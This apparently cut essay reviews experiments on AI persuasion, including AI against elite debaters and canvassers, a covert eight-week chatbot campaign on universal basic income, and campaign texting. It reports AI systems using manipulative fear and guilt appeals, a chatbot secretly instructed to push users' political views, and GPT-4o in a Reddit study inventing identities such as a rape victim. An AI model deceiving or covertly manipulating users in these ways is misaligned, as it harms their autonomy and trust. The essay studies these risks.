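The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions produced similar results on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

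Participants in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to take the actions offered in policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But Akbulut and colleagues compared how often people in each country acted, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate in general.

### From a signature to a costly act

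Most of the actions in these experiments required very little of people. Signing a petition meant filling in a short form and getting some emails, and most of the book buyers were choosing something they valued at less than a dollar. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues question whether their results would extend to decisions such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

Their first experiment gives a small hint of how the effect changes when an action demands more of people. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, but raised donations from participants' own bonuses by only 4.9% of the bonus. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of money. Still, the effect on donations didn't disappear when more money was at stake. People with a bonus of £2 or £4 gave 12p more after the persuasive conversation, about 4% of that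 group's average bonus.

Timing may matter as much as how demanding the action is. Participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, while a voter may have to act weeks later. In the studies of voters and political issues, only about a third of the change in opinion remained after a month, and none of the experiments on behaviour tested whether people would act after a delay. Changing one's diet is harder still, because it requires the same decision every day.

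A signature is a better guide to other quick decisions, such as joining a mailing list, making an impulse donation or picking one of several similar products. Companies and campaigns care about these decisions in their own right. A charity that gets 20 more signatures from every 100 conversations also gets 20 more email addresses, which it can use to ask for money later.

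## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The human persuaders in Salvi's debates and Liu's quiz were ordinary members of an online panel. *This House Debates AI* recruited experienced debaters, and its model ranked sixth among the 21 contestants, but outside raters scored those debates and the study didn't measure whether listeners changed their minds. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled human persuaders and also measured attitude change. Their four preregistered studies ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

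### The contest

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide or raising the state pension age. Each position included a drawback. The one on the monarchy mentioned taxpayers' money and an unelected head of state. A website then matched each participant at random with an AI that argued for the position, a human who did the same, or a control chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants could leave after two turns, and conversations ended after at most ten. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

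The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to provide facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study of political issues.

The AI models faced four groups of people. The random laypeople were Prolific members who had no preparation. The selected laypeople had come through a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 Prolific members held 9,475 conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

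| Human group | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
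| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI moved participants by about 12.9 points. The debaters had roughly two thirds of that effect, and the random laypeople from Prolific had a little over a third. The size of AI's lead therefore depends on the human comparison group, and it was nearly twice as large over the laypeople as over the debaters.

The three skilled groups had financial incentives to persuade. The best four people in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effect as a share of AI's. A debater who matched AI would have earned £15 per conversation, and the average was about £8.50. By comparison, the bonus in Liu's quiz averaged about £1.40 per persuader for the whole session. The debaters also chose the ten positions by voting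 for those they expected to argue most persuasively.

The canvassers worked under less favourable conditions than their hourly pay suggests. They had no paid research time, no practice conversations and no choice of issues, and fundraisers don't usually type arguments about topics like the state pension. They still did about as well as the tournament winners. But all 19 came from one firm, so the result is weaker evidence about professional persuaders in general than the size of the study might imply.

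AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points).

### Did any human beat AI?

Group averages could hide a few unusually persuasive individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies. Debaters who took part twice got two estimates each, for a total of 318. None of the estimates exceeded AI's. The highest, from a debater in the second study, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI's.

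These estimates pull each person's score towards the average for their group, because debaters in the first study held only about 18 conversations each on average, few enough for someone to score very well by luck. This adjustment also lowers the score of anyone who really is exceptional.

When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's. If every persuader had been exactly as good as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates. Someone who can match AI in this format may well exist, but there is no sign of one in this sample.

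### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for a second study to test whether persuaders could improve by studying the AI that beats them, as board game players have. Forty-three debaters returned.

The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the participant had moved. They could also see what the AI would have written instead at any point in those conversations. This was their first feedback on how persuasive they were.

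After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were about 10 words (19%) longer and made about 1.6 (54%) more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance. They moved participants by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

Eight hours is a short course, and months of practice with this kind of feedback might achieve more. The debaters were also limited by how fast a person can think and type, which coaching couldn't do much to change.

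### Holding AI to human speed

In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Researchers call this rate of producing text "throughput."

The second study tested how much throughput mattered by adding a constrained AI, limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to program, but the length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. So the researchers reset each model's target every day:

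target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 50 words and a model averaged 60 over the first half of the planned sample, the model's new target would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring its final average down to 50.

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI did 4.2 points better than the constrained version (2.8 to 5.5), about the same as its lead over the debaters.

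Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes this as giving the humans advantages and the AI handicaps until the two matched. That's accurate but incomplete, because the two changes had very unequal effects. Coaching may have added one point to the debaters' effect, while the constraint reduced the AI's by four.

This is the most informative result in the paper because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions of AI. Both versions used the same models and general instructions, so something about the limits made the AI less persuasive. Participants' ratings are a clue to what it was. Under the constraint, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned both fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much, and participants found the constrained AI more humanlike.

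The test can't show whether length or speed made the difference, because both changed at once. Length seems the more likely explanation. The constrained AI's conversations lasted about as many turns as the unconstrained AI's (6.4 and 6.5), so it delivered less text because its replies were shorter, not because the delay reduced the number of turns. Still, waiting a minute and a half for every reply may have made participants bored or distracted. Testing one AI that sends long replies slowly and another that sends short replies instantly would separate the two explanations.

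### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes mainly from how much information it delivers. Unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. In a linear fit across 13 conditions, including all the human groups in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

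The gap between humans and AI largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the number of claims. At the same number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the constrained AI was excluded from the analysis (interval −3.0 to 1.1) and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (−0.1 to 3.0).

The R² of 0.89 doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of who changes their mind, because each of the 13 points is an average over many conversations, which cancels out the differences between individual people. As in the *Science* study, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so longer messages or extra turns could have caused the persuasion. They did randomly assign the constraint, but it cut length, speed and claims together, so it can't isolate the effect of claims either.

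The debaters' own figures raise another difficulty. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 per conversation.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Turns | Words per conversation (rough) | Claims per conversation | Behind unconstrained AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 51 | 6.4 | 330 | 12 | 4.2 |
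| Coached debaters | 61 | 4.7 | 290 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The debaters tied with a constrained AI that made more than twice as many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts equally. Unconstrained AI made 37 claims to the debaters' 4.6, which is three doublings, and it led by 4.1 points, or about 1.4 points per doubling. Constrained AI was nearly one and a half doublings above the debaters, so at that rate it should have beaten them by about 1.9 points, which is above the 1.6-point upper end of the interval around the tie.

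The mismatch is small and based on rounded averages, but it suggests that the debaters were more persuasive per claim than AI, perhaps because they chose better claims or explained them more fully. The number of claims probably explains much, but not all, of AI's advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments also suggest this, since they found almost no relationship between citing sources and numbers and how much people changed their views.

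Newer models may also make more factual claims under the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the *Science* study's persuasion prompt and counted about two claims per message, nearly three times that study's average. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

Accuracy seems to have mattered little. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, yet the number of claims, true and false together, accounted for nearly all the differences in persuasion. This isn't very surprising, because someone in a 14-minute chat who reads a precise figure about pension costs usually can't tell whether it's right. Being wrong therefore makes a persuader hardly any less effective, at least during the conversation.

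### Is throughput an unfair advantage?

One way to read the tie is that AI's lead comes from speed and memory rather than skill. Debating competitions give both sides the same number of minutes, and when Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar, champions held AI to a draw with fewer turns and far fewer claims. If so, AI's lead should shrink wherever the medium limits how fast both sides can communicate. On the telephone, for example, a person and an AI can both speak at about 150 words a minute before the listener stops following.

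The opposite reading is that producing arguments quickly is itself the skill. Someone who could type instantly would still have to understand an objection, remember the relevant evidence and arrange it into 294 readable words, and AI does all of that in about a second. A tie between people and an AI slowed to their speed would not make the two equally useful, because a campaign that wants to change minds has no reason to slow its chatbot down and can run thousands of copies at once.

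The second reading seems right to me for predicting what happens when AI enters text conversations, to the extent that the medium stays the same.

This result is not enough to show that AI understands people better or builds better arguments, because the AI was no more persuasive per word than the debaters.

The website also widened the gap in throughput. Human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so the debaters had to retype whatever they wanted to use from their hours of research. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers.

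This is a serious limitation because much of AI's lead depends on throughput. A debater with fifty well-written paragraphs on file could send 200 words in a few seconds. A stock paragraph wouldn't answer the participant's exact objection as well as a fresh one, so AI might still win, but the study can't show by how much.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a control chatbot. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a strategy that had done well in the petition experiments.

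AI raised 14.7p more of each £1 than the canvassers did, and its effect was more than three times as large as theirs. An earlier version of the paper reported a smaller difference of 10.8p (95% interval 6.4p to 15.1p), with AI 17.2p above the control group and the canvassers 6.4p above it.

The "three times as effective" figure is much less certain than the difference between the two effects. In the earlier version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0p to 12.8p, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can produce almost any ratio.

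Participants also rated their partners on seven ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotion or helping someone plan when to give. AI scored higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one, and participants found it more empathetic. AI may have used all seven well, but uniformly higher scores may instead reflect a general preference for it, so these ratings are weak evidence of why participants gave.

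Linch objects that results from donations of fractions of a pound may not carry over to real giving. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, while these participants were dividing a small bonus they had just received. The canvassers also lacked the face-to-face contact their job normally involves. The study is good evidence that AI is better at raising small sums by text, but Hackenburg and colleagues say large or recurring donations could be different.

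### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. This was typically ten months after the conversation in the first two studies and five months after it in the canvasser study.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

At the follow-up, about 15% of AI's effect and about 5% of humans' effect remained, and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. These results are less certain than the original ones because the researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up and it included only people who chose to return.

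The *Science* study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If opinions kept fading at that rate every month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 within five months. If the 1.9 points that remained aren't due to chance, most of the fading seems to happen early, and a small part of the shift seems to last. A conversation in the last week before an election would then be worth far more to a campaign than the same conversation in spring.

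About four and a half months later, participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on their donations.

### Strangers paid to type

All four studies took place in writing, the medium that suits AI best. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that text is important in its own right, since campaigns send billions of text messages and some already use AI to talk with voters. They also cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled, non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

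These are reasonable grounds to doubt that a human voice and face would change the result much, but they don't show how much persuasiveness a canvasser loses by typing instead of talking on the doorstep. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an LLM about feminism, and their opinions moved in favour of feminism even when the model took neither side. AI can evidently influence people in speech, but the experiment had no human persuaders, so we still don't know whether AI keeps its lead over humans in spoken conversation.

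The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that AI's lead may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts, and they note that relationships can make messages unusually effective.

Participants weren't told whether they were talking with a person or an AI, and some might have been harder to persuade if they had known it was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues respond by citing Gallegos and colleagues, who found that AI labels didn't make written messages less persuasive. Many participants probably guessed anyway, because the AI could write 294 words in a second, much faster than a person can. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. Requiring chatbots to disclose that intent might therefore reduce persuasion more than requiring them to disclose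 that they are AIs.

Finally, the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour to stay and read. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that in mass persuasion a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but modest given that AI conversations cost almost nothing to produce.

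Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's success in these studies hasn't carried over to the real world because AI can't make people listen. This is plausible. If one person in a hundred agrees to a 14-minute chat and moves by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign contacted is about 0.13 points. A persuader who gets half the audience to listen and moves those people by only 2 points would shift the average by 1 point, nearly eight times as much.

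## Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

A political campaign has to find people who will listen, but chatbot users start conversations themselves, to plan a trip or ask about work. A company that wanted to change users' political views could alter the chatbot's standing instructions without telling them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice, but the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built for their 2026 field experiment argued much more subtly.

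### Eight weeks with an altered chatbot

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot had the usual features, such as web search and voice, and people could import their preferences from whichever AI they already used. After they had used it for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

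- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The overt group (632) also used the unaltered chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The covert instruction allowed the chatbot to mention UBI at most once per conversation, when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. The chatbot could then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". A second model checked these insertions and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

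Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because it comes up naturally in everyday conversations and few Americans have firm views on it. They paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. At the end, they measured attitudes with three questions. They also treated one of these, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
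|---|---|---|
| In SD units (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| On the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| As a vote, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a shift in the intended direction. The researchers had preregistered that test, so they didn't choose it to fit the result, but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up. The true effect could be zero, and it is very unlikely to be close to that of the overt conversation.

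### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. The average member of the group had about 65 conversations, of which about two mentioned UBI.

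Even when the chatbot mentioned universal basic income (UBI), it sometimes hedged instead of making a clear argument. It hedged more often when it was supposed to argue against UBI, because it tended to describe the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

The chatbot would have had fewer chances to persuade users on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

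To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by the share the instruction reached:

effect on those reached = effect on everyone assigned / extra share reached

Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD for people who received such an argument because they were in the covert group. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never received one, which seems reasonable. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of five unexplained.

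Length surely explains part of the difference between the covert and overt conversations. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt conversation.

Timing probably matters too. The overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read two sentences about UBI in August and answered at the end of September. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 for those the argument reached. People weren't randomly assigned to have such an opening, so this is only suggestive. In the studies of voters and political issues, roughly a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect of 0.36 SD faded at that rate, it would be about 0.12 a month later, which is less than four times the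 covert effect instead of ten times.

A follow-up survey four weeks later could have tested this. The researchers planned one but understandably cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, the "ten times" figure compares a fresh effect with one that had partly faded.

They also found that people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two groups averaged only 1.9 and 0.8 conversations with covert arguments, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect the effect of one more brief argument.

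### Could the chatbot persuade at all?

A null or tiny result could mean that the models were poor persuaders, so Velez and colleagues ran two checks. In one, in July 2026 before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. They instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and almost zero after nine weeks.

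In the other check, 1,000 people on Prolific talked with one of the two models behind the chatbot, about either universal basic income (UBI) or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

The checks showed that the models could persuade people and that opinions on UBI could change, but neither tested the restrained instruction itself. The social media chatbot could argue its position throughout a conversation that participants were paid to have, whereas the UBI chatbot was limited to two sentences in a conversation about something else. Participants also used Claude, the more persuasive model, less than DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the default, and only 28% of participants switched to Claude at any point during the eight weeks.

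### What users noticed

On a five-point scale, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher on whether it felt biased. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. These differences were only just significant after the researchers corrected for testing several questions at once.

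But they trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. Being paid for ten conversations a week may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a real company would lose customers.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because if its chatbot raised politics more often or argued harder, more people would notice. Participants did notice in the overt conversation, which they rated 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on how likely it was to be an attempt to persuade them. Outsiders could also detect a covert campaign by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking whether its answers change. This seems right for a campaign on a single issue that works through the chatbot's instructions.

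It's less clear how the result would extend to other kinds of influence. Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, including the obscure issue, the paid use and the added prompts about economics. But persuasion was also harder because participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive content, they had only recently started using this chatbot, and the models had no extra training in persuasion.

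A company could also slant its chatbot to the left or right in general instead of pushing one policy. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and one in ten thousand asked for a voting recommendation, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A company would therefore have about eleven times as many opportunities to apply a general slant as to campaign about an election, though an auditor would have correspondingly more chances to spot it.

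### Reach times effect

The number of minds a persuader changes is roughly

influence = people reached × average effect on each person reached

Laboratory experiments measure how much a conversation with AI persuades people, but not how many people would choose to have one, because the researchers pay everyone to take part. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledged this in the *Science* study and called people's limited willingness to sustain demanding political discussions with AI a critical bottleneck.

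CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but only with voters who reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS, reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters did.

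Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 people about a ballot measure. At that reply rate, 170 respond. If the chatbot is as effective with them as the overt conversation was in Velez's experiment, it changes 21% of their votes, or about 36, which is 0.36% of the people contacted.

| Method, for 10,000 people | People who receive the argument | Effect on each, in points | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
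| Overt conversation in a paid experiment | 10,000 | 21 | 2,100 |
| Campaign texts with a 1.7% reply rate | 170 | 21 | 36 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | About 5,100 | About 2 | 100 (interval −160 to 370) |

The covert chatbot has a larger estimated total influence than the campaign texts, even though its effect looked much smaller than that of the overt conversation. Its effect of 1 point is already an average that includes people it never reached. The estimate is too uncertain to establish that the chatbot would have more influence than the texts, but the ranking by effect per conversation is clearly a poor guide to the ranking by total influence.

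The figure of 36 votes is also a high estimate, because only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only their conversations won votes, the campaign would gain between four and seven. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that Tom Carroll, who runs the chatbot supplier Convos, said its chatbots send short messages in which they write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. That may well get more replies than a long message, but the conversations that persuaded people in experiments were long and full of information.

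AI telephone calls have done no better. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that a congressional candidate in Ohio tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Reach costs money, so campaigns compare methods by the cost of changing one mind:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to receive the message / effect on that person

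Chen, Kalla and colleagues used two survey experiments to estimate a cost of $48 to $75 for AI and $100 for traditional methods. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that AI and traditional methods were equally persuasive.

If each persuaded voter costs $60 and the effect is 10 percentage points, the campaign would be paying $6 for each person who had the conversation. The AI's side of a conversation costs far less than that, so nearly all the money must go on finding people and getting them to respond. A cheaper model would therefore hardly change the cost per persuaded voter, but a model twice as persuasive would halve it, as would finding people at half the price.

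Chen and colleagues also concluded that traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign can reach most of the people it wants by buying more advertising, but it can't get more people to answer a chatbot just by spending more. The estimate of $48 to $75 may hold for the first few thousand willing people but not for the next million. It also depends on assumptions about recruitment outside a survey, which a survey experiment can't test.

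### Arguments that nobody asked for

A chatbot may push people towards a view even when no company has told it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations to see how often this might happen. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and subjects that people wanted explained simply. Five LLMs answered, while an LLM played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

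In one study, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies to Reddit posts contained at least one persuasion technique, even though the chatbots had not been instructed to persuade. Of 372 popular comments that people had written under the same posts, 63.4% did.

This finding is less alarming given the techniques counted. The most common was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the AI replies. A chatbot makes a logical appeal whenever it gives a reason for its answer, which most users would want it to do. The AI replies were also probably longer than a typical Reddit comment, which would have given them more room for techniques.

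Logical appeals appeared in only 23% of the human comments, while people relied more on negative emotions and on their own experience. The chatbots offered encouragement in 53% of their replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. None of this shows that anybody changed their mind, because there were no human users. Even if everyday replies do persuade people, they may not all push in the same direction. A chatbot that persuades one person to rent and another to buy has influenced both without shifting the average opinion. Covert persuasion of the kind Velez and colleagues tested requires the arguments to favor the same side.

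### The experiment on Reddit

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested an LLM's persuasiveness on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Linch, they ran GPT-4o through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. GPT-4o also lied freely, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

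The result isn't solid, though if it were, it would be the best evidence that AI out-persuades people in a real setting. The researchers abandoned it, and it has other weaknesses. A percentile ranks the accounts against other users but doesn't measure how often they succeeded. If most users of the forum rarely change anyone's mind, a modest success rate is enough to reach the top 2%. Those users also chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so they aren't a controlled comparison group. People who post on the forum have asked others to change their minds, so they differ from the average voter at least as much as paid survey participants do.

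The false identities also complicate the comparison. Readers weigh an argument about sexual violence differently when it seems to come from a victim, and most human users couldn't honestly claim to be one. Linch argues instead that the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone who uses AI to manipulate people will lie too. That's a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't help separate the effect of the model's arguments from that of its invented biographies.

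OpenAI had earlier run a tamer test, in which it hired people to rate arguments written in the style of the same forum. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. The gap between 78 and 98 might reflect the lies, the live setting or the difference between rating an argument and being persuaded by it.

### Should the effect already be visible?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in the real world, we would have seen it by now. In the midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence campaigns have also done poorly. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.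 Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election results are weak evidence on this question. AI-generated advertisements can't answer a viewer's objections. Chatbots could, but they talked with very few people. Even if they had worked as well as in the laboratory, the example above suggests a shift of about a third of a point among the voters they contacted, which is too small to detect within a four-point polling error that has dozens of possible causes. So the midterms are evidence against AI having had a large effect on the outcome, but they don't show whether the conversations that took place were persuasive.

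Tadepalli's evidence on influence operations is better because those operators were motivated and unscrupulous. Most of their posts reached almost no one, which fits the idea that reach was the obstacle. The evidence also dates from 2024, when models were weaker.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's current persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This is lower than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues might suggest, since AI beat champion debaters and canvassers in them. Linch uses a much wider definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and gives more weight to a general impression of what AI has done in the world than to the experiments. The wider definition covers skills that the experiments didn't test, such as getting a stranger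 to stop and talk.

Other sceptics think the reach of AI persuasion will stay limited. Simon expects attention to remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

The main reply is that people might give chatbots attention that campaigns can't buy. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that personal time has always been the limit on persuasion. Friends and partners probably shape our views far more than strangers do, so an AI with ordinary persuasive skills could have a large influence on someone who talks with it every day. The experiment by Velez and colleagues found no growing effect over eight weeks of regular use, which is some evidence against this. But people were using the chatbot as a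 tool, and it brought up UBI about twice. Nobody has tested what happens when someone confides in a chatbot for a year and it returns to the same political point every week.

Default assistants could affect elections even if the effect on each user is tiny. If 20 million voters used an assistant and it shifted 1% of their votes, that would be 200,000 votes. The interval around Velez's estimate runs from a loss of 320,000 votes to a gain of 740,000. The effect would probably be smaller in an election, where people have firmer views and fewer conversations touch on the subject. Still, Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could decide a close race.

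Campaign texting has more room to improve in reach than in persuasiveness. Its total influence is the reply rate multiplied by the effect of each conversation, so tripling either would have the same result. Tripling the effect to 63 points isn't realistic, but raising the reply rate from 1.7% to about 5% might be, if campaigns learn to write better opening messages or voters get used to talking with chatbots.

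People may also get tired of these messages. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them to change their minds, and reports that they penalised both the attempt to persuade and the use of AI. Reactions to an imagined text message may not predict votes, but even a small penalty could outweigh the votes gained. In the example of 10,000 texts, 9,830 people don't reply. If the message turned just 0.4% of them against the campaign, it would lose more votes than it gained.

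## Replies to patients: chatbots against physicians

Research on replies to patients relies mostly on readers' ratings, unlike the persuasion experiments. Later studies followed the approach of one published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release.

### 195 questions from a Reddit forum

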